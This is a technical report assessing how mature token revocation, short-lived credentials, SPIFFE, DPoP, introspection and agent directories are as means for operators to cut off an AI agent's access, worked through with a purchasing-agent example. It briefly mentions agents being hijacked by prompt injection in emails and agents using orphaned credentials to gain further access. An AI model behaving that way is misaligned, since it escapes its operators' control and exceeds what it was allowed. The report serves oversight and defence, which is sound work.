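# Cutting off an AI agent's access: how mature are token revocation, credential status lists and agent identity standards?

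## What has to be cut off, and how maturity is judged

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by calling other systems, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or placing an order. It can do this only if those systems accept its credentials, the digital proofs of identity or permission that it presents with its requests. An operator can therefore stop an agent by withdrawing its credentials and having every service refuse them, which is what *containment* means here. Unlike other means, such as running the agent inside a sandbox or training the model differently, withdrawing credentials does not require control of the machine where the agent runs.

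Most of the tools for cutting off an agent's access come from ordinary identity management. Engineers built them for people and conventional software, some of them more than a decade ago, and it is not obvious how well they work for agents.

### How an agent gets access

The usual starting point is OAuth 2.0, a framework for giving an application limited access to someone's account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that it was meant to replace the practice of giving outside applications the account's password. An application with the password had far more access than it needed, and the owner could revoke that access only by changing the password, which cut off every other application using it. Anyone who gives an agent their own login today has the same problems. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes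 this as a common pattern.

OAuth separates four roles. Suppose a manager wants a purchasing agent to read suppliers' messages in her mailbox. She is the resource owner, the agent is the client, and the mail service is the resource server. The fourth role belongs to the *authorization server*, or issuer, the system that issues tokens to the agent and can revoke them. The steps run as follows:

1. The agent requests authorization, and the manager approves, preferably by logging in at the authorization server.
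2. The agent receives a grant, a credential that represents her approval.
3. The agent authenticates itself to the authorization server, presents the grant and gets an access token in return.
4. The agent sends the access token to the mail service with its request. The mail service validates the token and, if it is valid, serves the request.

The manager's password never reaches the agent. A company can also arrange access in advance with no person at the screen, and the agent's own client credentials then serve as the grant. A *relying party* is any service that accepts a token or credential and decides whether to act on it, such as the mail service or a supplier's ordering system.

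An *access token* is the credential an agent presents with each request to a service. A *refresh token* lasts longer and is used only to obtain new access tokens. The agent sends it to the authorization server, never to the services. When a service rejects an access token, the normal OAuth procedure is for the client to present its refresh token and get a new access token. Revoking the access token but not the refresh token therefore delays the agent by only about one round trip to the authorization server.

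Hardt allows two designs for the access token. An opaque token is a reference number that the service has to look up. A *self-contained token* carries signed authorization data, usually as a JSON Web Token (JWT), so a service can check it without contacting the issuer. This makes self-contained tokens fast and convenient at scale, but a service that checks only the signature will not detect that the issuer has withdrawn the token.

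Tokens also differ in who can use them. A *bearer token* works for whoever holds it. NIST warns that such tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, where another person or program can obtain them. A *sender-constrained token* works only if the sender proves it holds a particular private key; Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) is one protocol for this. If somebody has copied a bearer token from an agent's log, shutting down the agent's process doesn't disable the copy, so services have to refuse it.

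### Who it is, what it may do, and whether it still may

Discussions of agent identity often merge three questions, the first two of which are known as authentication and authorization. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, carefully separates these two. Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether policy and delegation allow the requested action. An agent can prove its identity and hold a valid token but still lack authority from a particular person for a particular action.

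To cut an agent off, a system must be able to check whether a permission granted earlier still holds. A self-contained token can show who the agent is and what it was allowed to do when the token was issued. Its only indication of whether that permission still holds is an expiry time, because the signature stays valid even if the issuer has since withdrawn the permission. A system can therefore have excellent authentication and fine-grained permissions and still be slow to cut an agent off.

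An agent's identity can mean several things. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions and tools), the running workload, and the authority delegated by a person or organisation. A *workload identity* is an identity given to a running piece of software rather than to a person. One configured agent may run as thousands of workloads at once. Delegated authority is passed separately, for example in an OAuth token, and the first agent may pass it on to others. A *delegation chain* is the sequence by which authority passes from a person to an agent and then to further agents.

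"Cut off the agent" is therefore an ambiguous order that could mean one running copy, every copy, the authority that came from one manager, or everything further down the chain as well. Withdrawing one part of the agent's access can also leave another part working. If the operator withdraws a delegated token but leaves the workload's identity valid, the agent may authenticate again and request another token. If the operator withdraws only the workload identity, tokens already issued may keep working until they expire.

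### Taking permission back

*Token revocation* means that the issuer declares a token invalid before it expires. According to the abstract of the OAuth revocation standard, as reproduced in Muonics' *Oauth Workgroup RFCs*, a revocation request invalidates the token itself and, if applicable, other tokens based on the same grant. However, revocation has no effect at a service that isn't informed of it.

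A relying party can ask the issuer whether a token is still valid, which is called *token introspection*. It can also fetch a *status list*, a signed, compressed array that holds each credential's status at a numbered position, and read the entry at the credential's number. Or the issuer can notify relying parties without being asked.

OAuth 2.0 describes in detail how an agent gets access but not how a service learns that access has ended, because Hardt places the interaction between the authorization server and the resource server outside the specification. Later specifications cover this, but a service has to adopt them. This is presumably why Surapani and colleagues, in their comparison of credential types, list the revocability of OAuth tokens only as "deployment-dependent".

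The measure of success is the *exposure window*, the time from the decision to cut an agent off until every service refuses it. If nine services refuse the agent within a second and a tenth takes an hour, the exposure window is an hour.

An agent's access can be withdrawn without deleting the agent. Surapani and colleagues recommend four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended, retired), partly to keep revocation distinct from deletion and to preserve audit records. They list routine reasons for revocation, such as a finished task, and sudden ones, such as a leaked credential, an abnormal pattern of calls, or a detected prompt injection (text the agent reads that hijacks its behaviour).

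### From draft to standard

Much of the evidence about these tools is in standards documents, whose labels are easy to misread. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, works through *Internet-Drafts*, working documents that anyone may submit. *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* (Farrel and Crocker, 2014) explains how to tell a draft's status from its file name. A name beginning "draft-lastname-…" marks an individual draft, which has no endorsement, while "draft-ietf-groupname-…" marks a working-group draft, which a group has adopted and now controls. Adoption does not mean approval. The group may still rewrite the text, drop it, or pursue a rival alongside it, and the IETF sometimes publishes more than one version when no consensus emerges.

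Salz and Bradner (2026) write in *The Internet Standards Process* that no draft has formal status, that drafts expire if nobody changes them for six months, and that they may "sink from sight". Their document is itself a draft. Its file name begins "draft-ietf-procon-2026bis", which shows that a working group called procon has adopted it (2026 is the number of the 1996 rulebook under revision, not the year). In July 2026, the group's list of documents, IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, showed it still in last call, the group's final round of comments. Much of the activity on agent identity is still in drafts, and the phrase "an IETF draft" may describe years of group work or something one person has just uploaded.

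A draft that wins rough consensus, first in the group and then across the IETF, can be published as an RFC (Request for Comments). Not every RFC is a standard; Farrel and Crocker's guide, for instance, is only informational. Specifications on the standards track start as Proposed Standards. Kolkman, Bradner and Turner (2014), in *Characterization of Proposed Standards*, describe these as stable, widely reviewed and free of known technical omissions, but add that they usually need neither implementation nor operational experience to reach that status.

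For the higher rank, Internet Standard, *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) requires at least two independent implementations that work together, widespread deployment and successful operation. But people rarely seek this promotion, and Kolkman and colleagues note that most popular IETF protocols remain Proposed Standards. A Proposed Standard may therefore be in daily use across the internet or never have been run, so the two ranks alone are not enough to judge a protocol's maturity.

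The top label means more at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises one family of digital credentials. According to W3C's *Considerations on the final maturity stage of group deliverables*, a Recommendation has the consortium's endorsement, a stable set of features, adequate implementation experience and a test suite. The stage before it, Candidate Recommendation, has neither the endorsement nor the same requirement for implementation experience, and some groups stop there on purpose. Older documents also mention an intermediate stage, Proposed Recommendation, which W3C abolished on 18 August 2025 (W3C, 2025). At the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login protocol OpenID Connect, the last stage is a Final Specification, which the members approve by vote.

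Even the strongest of these labels does not guarantee that revocation works in practice. Two implementations can pass the same test suite while almost no service runs either of them. Specifications also contain options, so two conforming services may behave quite differently when an issuer revokes a token. A specification can also define a message announcing that access has ended without giving anyone a reason to act on it.

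### The yardstick

Published assessments of these tools differ. Otsuka and colleagues rate "WIMSE/SPIFFE" as a single item and call it available, meaning production-ready. SPIFFE is a framework for giving identities to running software, and WIMSE is newer work on workload identity across several systems. NIST counts SPIFFE among the foundations and WIMSE among the emerging standards. The difference may come only from grouping the two, but someone deciding what to deploy would want them rated separately.

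The maturity scale used in the following sections was devised for this report, and no standards body has endorsed it. It has four criteria: how far along the specification is, whether independent implementations exist and work together, whether anyone has run the mechanism in production at scale and for years, and what evidence there is from deployments of AI agents or experiments with them.

| Test | Established | Emerging | Frontier |
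|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Finished | Finished or nearly finished | Competing drafts |
| Independent implementations | Several that work together | Some | Prototypes, with interoperability unproven |
| Production use at scale | Long | Short or narrow | None to speak of |
| Evidence from AI agents | Required only where agents pose a new problem | Little | Demonstrations at most |

The last row needs justification. Evidence from agents is thin almost everywhere, in part because few organisations manage agents as identities in their own right (Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 21.9%). If the scale required a long record with agents, nothing would count as established. Some mechanisms don't need one. For example, an authorization server revokes a token the same way whether a language model or a payroll script holds it, so the record with ordinary software carries over. But where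 the difficulty comes from something agents do and payroll scripts mostly don't, such as creating sub-agents and passing authority to them, a tool needs evidence from use with agents.

Mechanisms will sometimes be more mature on one measure than on another. A working-group draft can describe something already in wide use, and a finished standard can sit unused. In such cases the rating follows the weaker result, which is cautious but will occasionally underrate a good tool. The scale measures only maturity, so an established mechanism can still leave an agent running for an hour if its designers built it that way.

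### The running example

The steps that follow use the example of a company whose purchasing agent makes 30 calls a minute to outside systems. The agent holds a self-contained, one-hour access token for mail and an opaque token for the accounting system. It also has a credential that it shows to a supplier, which runs its own systems, and it has passed part of its authority to a sub-agent. At 10:00 the company decides to cut off the purchasing agent.

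The mail token does not change at that moment. Its signature still verifies, it has not expired, and the mail service normally has no need to contact the issuer. The accounting system has to look up its opaque token, so a revocation can reach it, provided that it checks again and does not reuse an earlier answer. Cutting off access at the supplier is harder because the operator does not control the supplier, which will refuse the credential only if it checks a status published by the credential's issuer or receives a notice that it trusts. The sub-agent may by now hold its own tokens, and revoking the purchasing agent's tokens may or may not invalidate those.

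The operator has to find and withdraw each of these permissions, notify whoever relies on it, and then confirm that the calls have stopped. Until then, the agent can keep making a call every two seconds.

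## Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

The company in the running example can withdraw the purchasing agent's permissions at 10:00 only if the agent has its own credentials. If the manager typed her mailbox password into the agent's settings during a pilot, the company would have to change that password, and her phone would lose access to the mailbox too.

Shared API keys cause the same trouble among programs. An API key is a fixed secret string that a program sends with its requests to another system. If the purchasing agent, the payroll script and a reporting tool all use one key for the accounting system, revoking that key stops all three. Whoever is on duty at 10:00 has to decide whether to stop payroll in order to stop the agent, and the agent can make another 150 API calls while they spend five minutes discussing it by phone. The accounting system's log is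 little help in telling the programs apart, because all three appear under the same key.

One agent may also need several keys. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, give the example of a supply-chain agent with keys for a shipping provider, a warehouse system, a customs service and the company's own planning software. Cutting off this agent means revoking four keys in four places. Surapani and colleagues describe revocation of such keys as manual and irregular, so somebody has to remember each one.

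### Five habits that make an agent hard to stop

NIST took public comments on its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* from February to April 2026 and drew on them in the post *Back to the Future*. The post criticises five practices: sharing credentials, using static or long-lived ones, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. It treats these mainly as problems of theft and accountability, but they also make agents harder to cut off.

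If the operator overlooks one copy of a long-lived key, that copy may work for years. Broad access increases the number of services that have to refuse the agent. NIST adds that an agent may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any longer, and use them to gain further access. Revoking the agent's own tokens does not disable a password it found in an old file.

An agent on an employee's laptop often runs under her account, so it has all her permissions and can use any credentials stored in her files. NIST notes that such deployments make it hard to keep a central record of agents, so the company may not know that the agent exists.

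Asking a person to approve an agent's actions does not replace credential controls, because an agent that asks too often trains its user to approve without reading. NIST compares this with attacks in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one out of weariness. Prompts that let an agent ask its user for information create another risk. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, supports such prompts but warns against using them for sensitive data. A user who types a password into one has given the agent a credential that the operator doesn't know about.

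### Registering the agent and separating its rights

Preparation starts with a record of the agent, including a named owner. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group with contributors from Google, Amazon, IBM and others, calls for registering every agent, however low its risk. Surapani and colleagues propose a long list of fields, including the agent's model, its memory stores and its right to create sub-agents. In an emergency, the security team most needs the owner's name, to know whom to call, and the list of services where the agent holds credentials, to know where to revoke them.

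That list goes out of date easily. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments when someone adds a tool, without anyone deploying new code. They want each addition to require fresh approval. Without that rule, the company may revoke everything on the agent's record and still leave the agent with a token for a service added last week.

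The agent needs an identity separate from the people it serves. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes an agent's own rights from those it exercises on someone else's behalf. When an agent acts for someone else, it recommends tokens that name both the agent and the person. An issuer can then refuse tokens to the purchasing agent while the manager keeps working, and a service can log which of them made a request.

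One identity per agent may still be too coarse, because the operator may want to stop only one running copy. The coalition recommends giving each running instance its own identity, derived from a lasting record of the agent's code, configuration and policy. An operator could then suspend one instance, or use the record to suspend all of them. The same paper also allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share a service account, with a label for the group. This brings back the shared-key problem on a smaller scale, unless the tokens also identify the individual member.

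The issuer should then limit what each token can be used for. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft NIST report for federal agencies and their cloud providers, requires every token to state its *audience*, the service it is for, and requires services to reject tokens with a wrong or missing audience. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an invoice-processing agent with separate credentials for reading invoices, reading purchase orders and making payments under strict limits. Under the example policy, the agent may pay up to 5,000, only to approved suppliers, and only while its risk score stays below 70. If it starts paying an unfamiliar supplier, the security team can withdraw the payment credential and still let the agent read invoices and purchase orders.

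Narrow tokens limit what an agent can do during the exposure window, though they don't shorten it. Another 1,800 requests would be a nuisance if they only read a mailbox, but could ruin a small company if they were purchase orders. Ordinary OAuth permissions can only be narrowed so far. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as "email.send" does not specify the task or the permitted recipients. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, let a token carry more detailed conditions, but the receiving service has to interpret and enforce them.

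Separate OAuth clients and audience-restricted tokens are *established*, because agents pose no new problem for them. Detailed permissions that match a task described in ordinary language are still *frontier*, because Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for expressing them.

### Getting a first credential with SPIFFE

An agent has to authenticate itself before an issuer gives it a token. If it does so with a fixed secret from a configuration file, all its short-lived tokens depend on one long-lived credential, and anyone who copies the file can request tokens as the agent. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. They propose authenticating the running software first and granting authority for particular actions separately.

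SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) provides this first identity. Each workload gets a name that looks like a web address, made up of the organisation's domain and a path such as "agents/purchasing". The process usually runs like this:

1. An administrator registers a rule in advance, for example that a process in a certain container, on a certain group of machines, may have the purchasing agent's name.
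2. When the agent starts, it asks a SPIFFE component on the same machine for its identity. It presents no password.
3. The component gathers facts about the process from the operating system or the container platform and compares them with the rule. This check is *attestation*.
4. If the facts match, the agent receives a short-lived identity document, either a certificate with a matching private key or a signed JWT.
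5. The component replaces the document before it expires, for as long as the process keeps running and the rule remains in place.

The agent can then present the document to the authorization server to obtain access tokens. The administrator cuts the agent off at this level by deleting the rule. The agent gets no further documents, but the one it has remains valid until it expires.

Attestation shows which program is running but doesn't show whether it is behaving well. If a malicious email has hijacked the purchasing agent, it is still the same program in the same container, so it will pass attestation. Delegated authority still has to come in a separate token.

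The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a stricter check for high-risk agents, in which an attestation service would compare the loaded model with a signed manifest listing the approved model and version. A mismatch would block high-impact actions and trigger revocation. This would detect a replaced model, but not manipulation of the approved model through its inputs.

SPIFFE is *established* on servers and cloud platforms that a company controls. Engineers used it for ordinary workloads before agents arrived, and attestation does not depend on what the workload does. SPIFFE is *emerging* at best for agents on employees' laptops, because the company has less control over those machines, which makes the facts the component gathers there weaker evidence. The model manifest is *frontier* because the coalition presents it as a design rather than reporting on its use in production.

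### Binding tokens to a key

Mutual TLS and DPoP are OAuth's two standard ways of making a token sender-constrained, so that a copy is useless without the agent's private key.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Usually only the server identifies itself with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client does so too. When the purchasing agent requests an access token over mutual TLS, the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the agent's certificate into the token. To use the token, the agent must connect to the mail service with the same certificate and prove during connection setup that it holds the matching private key. The mail service refuses the request if the certificate's fingerprint differs from the one in the token.

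This is awkward when a gateway ends the encrypted connection before the request reaches the service, because the service never sees the client's certificate. DPoP puts the proof in the request instead. The agent creates a pair of keys and sends a short statement with its token request, containing the public key and signed with the private one. The authorization server ties the token to that public key. For each later call, the agent signs a new statement containing the request method, the address, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature and the key, and confirms that the statement is recent and matches the request. An agent making 30 calls a minute signs 30 statements in that time, which is negligible work for a computer.

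Kasselman (2026), an individual Internet-Draft on agent authentication, likewise separates authentication in the connection from authentication in the message and covers the limitations of each.

Binding a token to a private key makes shutting down a machine more effective. If the key is stored in hardware that prevents copying, a token stolen from a log can't be used on another machine, so switching off the original machine disables the stolen copies too. But if the key is stored in the same configuration file as the token, a thief who copies the file gets both.

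Binding does not stop a legitimate agent from misbehaving. The purchasing agent has its own key and can use it to sign a harmful request. If the agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's email, the attacker doesn't need to steal anything, because the agent makes the call and supplies a valid proof. Surapani and colleagues' comparison of credentials notes that such a token proves "possession, not semantic task authorization".

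Galluzzo and Regenscheid list four capabilities that can justify adjusting token lifetimes: revocation, detection of compromised tokens, registration of devices or network addresses, and proof of possession. A longer lifetime is reasonable if theft is the main worry and binding tokens to their holder has removed most of that risk. If the worry is the agent itself, binding doesn't justify a longer lifetime, which would let the agent keep its access for longer after a cut-off.

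Mutual TLS binding is *established*. Machines have used certificates to authenticate for decades, and the OAuth specification for binding tokens to certificates dates from 2020. DPoP is *emerging*. Its specification was finished in 2023 and NIST recommends it to protect against token theft, but it has been used in production for less time, and every service that accepts the token has to implement the DPoP check.

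### Choosing a lifetime

Suppose the issuer stops renewing the purchasing agent's mail token. The mail service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, without consulting the issuer, so the agent can keep using the service until its current token expires. If the agent makes *r* calls a minute and each token lasts *L* minutes, it can make at most *r* × *L* more calls. The average is half that if the cut-off falls at a random point in the token's life.

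| Token lifetime | Most calls after 10:00 | Average | Renewals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,800 | 900 | 24 |
| 15 minutes | 450 | 225 | 96 |
| 5 minutes | 150 | 75 | 288 |

These figures depend on the refusal to renew, because a working refresh token would let the agent carry on.

The averages also hold only if the agent renews its token at expiry. Many programs renew early to avoid interruptions. If the agent replaces its one-hour token every 50 minutes, the token has between 10 and 60 minutes left, and the average rises from 900 calls to 1,050. Services also commonly tolerate small differences between clocks, and each minute of tolerance adds 30 calls.

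When an agent holds several tokens, the exposure window depends on the one that expires last. If *n* tokens have the same lifetime and randomly spread expiry times, the last to expire will on average have *n*/(*n* + 1) of its lifetime left. For nine tokens, that is 54 minutes if each lasts an hour, and four and a half minutes if each lasts five minutes. An operator planning for an agent that uses many services should therefore assume the exposure window is the full token lifetime, not half of it.

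Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally recommend that access tokens last at most one hour, with shorter periods for riskier resources, and ask cloud providers to make the lifetime configurable. Their text is an initial public draft, and they specifically invited comments on this point before the comment period closed in January 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends shorter lifetimes for delegated tokens, from seconds to minutes. This range suits the purchasing agent better, given how much the agent can do in an hour.

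Short-lived tokens put more load on the issuer. A company running 1,000 agents with three tokens each would need fewer than one renewal a second with one-hour tokens, but ten a second with five-minute tokens. Huang and colleagues worry about this load and illustrate it, without measurements, by imagining a shop with thousands of personal assistants that each exist for only a few minutes. The load in their example comes from creating so many agents. Longer token lifetimes would not reduce it, because an assistant that lives for three minutes never needs to renew a five-minute token.

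The more serious drawback is dependence on the issuer. If the authorization server goes down for ten minutes and agents renew only at expiry, every agent with a five-minute token loses access for five to ten minutes. With one-hour tokens, only about one in six expires during the outage, and agents that renew ten minutes early are unaffected. Expiry alone cannot provide both fast cut-off and protection from outages, because a token that lasts through a ten-minute outage also stays valid for ten minutes after a cut-off.

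A company can set a different token lifetime for each service. The purchasing agent might get five-minute tokens for placing orders and one-hour tokens for reading the product catalogue. The agent would then quickly lose its ability to spend money if the company cut off its access, and a brief failure of the issuer would interrupt only part of its work. For high-risk applications, Galluzzo and Regenscheid also suggest single-use tokens.

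Galluzzo and Regenscheid value refresh tokens because the issuer can stop producing new access tokens without having to make every existing one revocable. For software, they want extra protection around refresh tokens, including detection of compromise and registration of the device. For more sensitive processes, they suggest not using refresh tokens and making the client authenticate again. This is easy for an agent, since it can present a new SPIFFE document without human involvement.

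These limits all depend on the issuer's signing key being safe, because anyone who steals it can write any expiry time into a token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an attack in which intruders forged tokens with a stolen key and took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency. They recommend using a signing key for no more than 30 days when a cloud provider shares it among several customers.

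Short-lived tokens are *established*. The mechanism is the ordinary expiry check, and agents present no new difficulty for it.

### Suspending an agent without deleting it

An operator also needs somewhere to record that the agent should have no further access. The four states proposed by Surapani and colleagues could work as follows for the purchasing agent:

| State | What the issuer does | Typical occasion |
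|---|---|---|
| Registered | Holds a record and an owner, but issues no tokens | The agent awaits approval |
| Active | Issues and renews tokens within the agent's permissions | Normal work |
| Suspended | Refuses new tokens and renewals, and keeps the record and settings | An alarm at 10:00 |
| Retired | Permanently refuses the identity and keeps the record for audit | The project has ended |

Being able to suspend an agent makes it easier to act on a doubtful alarm, because an operator can reverse a suspension in minutes. If the only option is deletion, rebuilding permissions after a false alarm may take a day, so the person on duty will want to be sure the alarm is real before acting. Retiring an agent takes more work, as the Coalition for Secure AI requires the organisation to invalidate the agent's tokens, securely erase its private keys and revoke any authority it has passed on.

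Suspending an agent does not by itself stop the mail service from accepting its old token, which works until it expires. Organisations also lack a common set of agent states. The coalition's example registry uses "active, revoked, deprecated", so one organisation's "suspended" may have no equivalent in another's system. Disabling an account within a single directory is *established*, while agent states that mean the same thing across organisations are *frontier*.

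Identity companies now sell directories designed for agents. Microsoft previewed Entra Agent ID in May 2025 and widened the preview that November, according to its announcement. By June 2026, Microsoft described the product as generally available in its documentation. Entra Agent ID includes a policy template for blocking sign-ins by high-risk agents and a "soft-delete" function for agent identities. The documentation also covers agents hosted with other providers, such as Amazon Bedrock.

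Not every part of the product is generally available. The same documentation marked the wizard for creating agent identities as a preview. In August 2026, EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of Microsoft's documentation, still listed the product's lifecycle policies as a preview. Microsoft warned on a May 2026 page that the feature giving agents user accounts in Power Platform, its tool for building business applications, was not meant for production. A company that plans to rely on automatic suspension should check the status of that function.

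Okta for AI Agents finds unregistered agents, assigns them human owners and includes a "kill switch". It became generally available on 30 April 2026 according to a support article by Okta (2026), or in May according to a later press release. According to the support article, it covers only connections between people and agents, but by August Okta was also advertising connections between agents.

On 24 August, Okta (2026) announced the general availability of Agent SSO, which registers agents and gives them short-lived tokens in place of stored credentials. More than 20,000 customers use the core login product that now includes Agent SSO, but they do not necessarily use it for agents. Agent SSO works only with agents that support Cross App Access, an extension of OAuth, and Okta's announcement lists 14 providers with ready-made integrations. The kill switch is part of Okta for AI Agents, which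 is sold separately, so companies with only Agent SSO do not get it.

Agent directories are *emerging*. Customers can buy them and use them in production, but they have been generally available for only months, and some of the functions that matter most for cutting off an agent are newer still. The options for consumers' agents are less mature. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is exploring ways to give an agent its own authenticator tied to its user, but this work is at an early stage. Until it matures, many people will probably keep giving agents their passwords, and shops will struggle to tell an agent from its owner.

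Figures on current practice come largely from companies that sell products to improve it. Okta reports that only 34% of organisations apply the same security controls to agents as to human workers, and that most agents reach company data through static API keys, one-off OAuth grants and custom integrations. The 34% figure deserves caution, although it fits what NIST heard from commenters. Surapani and colleagues also cite studies that found static keys are often mishandled, though these cover software secrets in general. Microsoft learned from its first preview that few organisations knew how many agents they had. Organisations that don't know need to find their agents before deciding how long tokens should last.

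## Revoking tokens at the issuer

The issuer can declare the purchasing agent's one-hour token invalid at 10:00 rather than wait for it to expire. OAuth has had a standard request for this since 2013, but the request takes effect only at services that check with the issuer.

### The revocation request

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a revocation endpoint, an address at the authorization server to which a client sends tokens it no longer needs. The specification is mainly for cleanup. When someone uninstalls an app, the app sends its tokens to the endpoint, and the old permission disappears from the list the user sees.

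A request goes through these steps:

1. The client sends the token over an encrypted connection, together with its own credentials. It may add a hint about whether this is an access token or a refresh token. If the hint is wrong, the server has to search its other token types as well.
2. The server checks the client's credentials.
3. The server checks that it issued the token to this client, and refuses the request if it did not.
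4. The server invalidates the token and returns the status code 200, which means success.

The client in this procedure is the agent, so a security team needs the agent's credentials and the exact text of the token to use the endpoint. If both exist only in the agent's memory, the team can't send a valid request, and a misbehaving agent can't be relied on to send one. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the specification "does not intend to provide countermeasures against token theft and abuse".

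In an emergency, operators are more likely to use the authorization server's administration console or its own API. RFC 7009 allows a server to invalidate tokens in response to a threat and a resource owner to withdraw a grant, and it requires clients to handle tokens that stop working at any time. But it doesn't standardise the administrator's controls, so a procedure written for one company's server may not work on another's.

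The endpoint also takes one token at a time. If 2,000 employees have each connected the same agent to their mailbox, the agent holds 2,000 refresh tokens, and revoking them takes 2,000 requests. At 20 requests a second, that takes 100 seconds, provided somebody has a complete list of the tokens. A control that ends all of one client's grants at once is much better suited to cutting off an agent, so it helps to know before an incident whether the server has one.

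### Access tokens, refresh tokens and the common mistake

The effect of a request depends on which token the client sends.

| Token sent | That token | Other tokens from the same grant |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | Every server has to support its revocation | The server should also invalidate the access tokens, if it can revoke access tokens at all |
| Access token | Servers should support its revocation, but some return an "unsupported" error | The server may revoke the refresh token, but doesn't have to |

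Operators commonly make the mistake of revoking only the access token. The agent's OAuth library then uses the refresh token, which is still valid, to obtain a new access token. The agent loses perhaps one call, even though the operator's screen shows a successful revocation.

Sending the refresh token for revocation is safer than sending an access token, because it stops renewal and the server should also revoke the related access tokens. That second step is only a recommendation, and it doesn't apply to servers that can't revoke access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that on those servers, access tokens stay valid after the refresh token is revoked. Neither request affects tokens from a different grant. If the manager connected the agent twice, once during the pilot and once afterwards, the agent may have two refresh tokens and need only one to keep its access.

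### What a success response leaves open

A server returns 200 whether it has revoked the token or the token was already invalid. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that the client couldn't do anything useful with an error, and that an invalid token already meets the aim of revocation. That is sensible for an app discarding its own tokens, but risky for an operator copying tokens out of a log. If the operator leaves off the last character, the server finds no such token and reports success. Some servers also replace the refresh token at each renewal, so an operator who revokes an old one can get a 200 while the agent keeps using the current one.

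Even a correct revocation may take time to spread. A large authorization server runs on many machines, and some may still accept a token that others have already invalidated. Lodderstedt and colleagues ask implementers to keep this delay short but set no maximum. A 503 response means that the server was unavailable, and the client must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

The issuer's 200 response doesn't show whether the mail service still accepts the token, and the service may never have contacted the issuer about it. For self-contained tokens, RFC 7009 mentions either short lifetimes or a further exchange between the issuer and the service, which was "currently non-standardized" in 2013.

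In an emergency, an attacker could also set up a counterfeit revocation endpoint and collect working tokens from the people trying to disable them. The risk is small, but operators should have the real address in their instructions beforehand, and shouldn't take it from an email about the incident.

### Introspection and its price

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), published as RFC 7662, describes the standard way for a service to check with the token's issuer whether a token has been revoked. When the purchasing agent presents its opaque token, the accounting system sends the token to the issuer along with its own credentials. The issuer checks everything that applies, including expiry, revocation and whether this service may accept the token. It then returns a response whose only required field, "active", is true or false.

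If a token is active, the issuer can add details such as its permissions, the client and the person who authorized it. If the token is inactive, the issuer should return only "false". It gives the same answer whether the token has expired, was revoked or never existed, or the accounting system has no right to ask about it. This keeps the issuer's internal records private. It also means that a refusal in the accounting system's log at 10:01 doesn't prove the revocation worked, because the token may have expired.

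Introspection requires one request to the issuer for each call the agent makes, unless the service reuses earlier answers. Richer allows this caching but notes that a revoked token then keeps working until the stored answer expires. The table assumes that all 30 of the agent's calls each minute go to services that introspect. The last column is for a company with 1,000 such agents.

| How long the service reuses an answer | Most calls after revocation | Queries a minute, one agent | Queries a second, 1,000 agents |
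|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 30 | 500 |
| 10 seconds | 5 | 6 | 100 |
| 1 minute | 30 | 1 | 17 |
| 5 minutes | 150 | 0.2 | 3 |

If the agent makes *r* calls a minute and the service keeps each answer for *c* minutes, up to about *r* × *c* calls get through after revocation, and the service sends about 1/*c* queries a minute. Multiplying the two gives *r*, whatever the value of *c*. Halving the number of late calls therefore doubles the number of queries. (This holds as long as the service keeps answers for longer than the gap between calls.)

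If a service caches its answer about an opaque token for five minutes, the token can keep working after revocation for up to five minutes, the same as a five-minute self-contained token that the issuer has stopped renewing. But each service chooses how long to cache, whereas the issuer chooses a token's lifetime. RFC 7662 forbids a service from reusing an answer beyond the expiry time stated in it, so a service could keep an answer about a one-hour token for nearly an hour and still conform. An operator who has switched to opaque tokens to cut agents off quickly needs to ask every service for its cache setting.

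Each service also has to decide what to do when the issuer doesn't respond. If it refuses all tokens, an outage at the issuer locks out every agent and probably many people. If it accepts them, an agent whose token the issuer has just revoked can keep working during the outage. Refusing is better for orders and payments, since a delayed purchase usually costs less than an unauthorized one.

### The accounting token and the mail token

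At 10:00 the operator revokes the purchasing agent's refresh tokens and access tokens, and the issuer records both access tokens as invalid.

The accounting system caches answers for one minute. If it last queried the issuer at 09:59:50, it accepts the agent's calls until 10:00:50, then sends a new query, receives "false" and refuses. Without caching, it would refuse the first call after 10:00. The check applies only to new requests, so a large export that the agent started at 09:59 may run to completion unless the accounting system checks again partway through or someone cancels the job.

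The agent obtained its mail token at 09:40, so the mail service accepts it until 10:40. The revocation only stops the agent from renewing the token.

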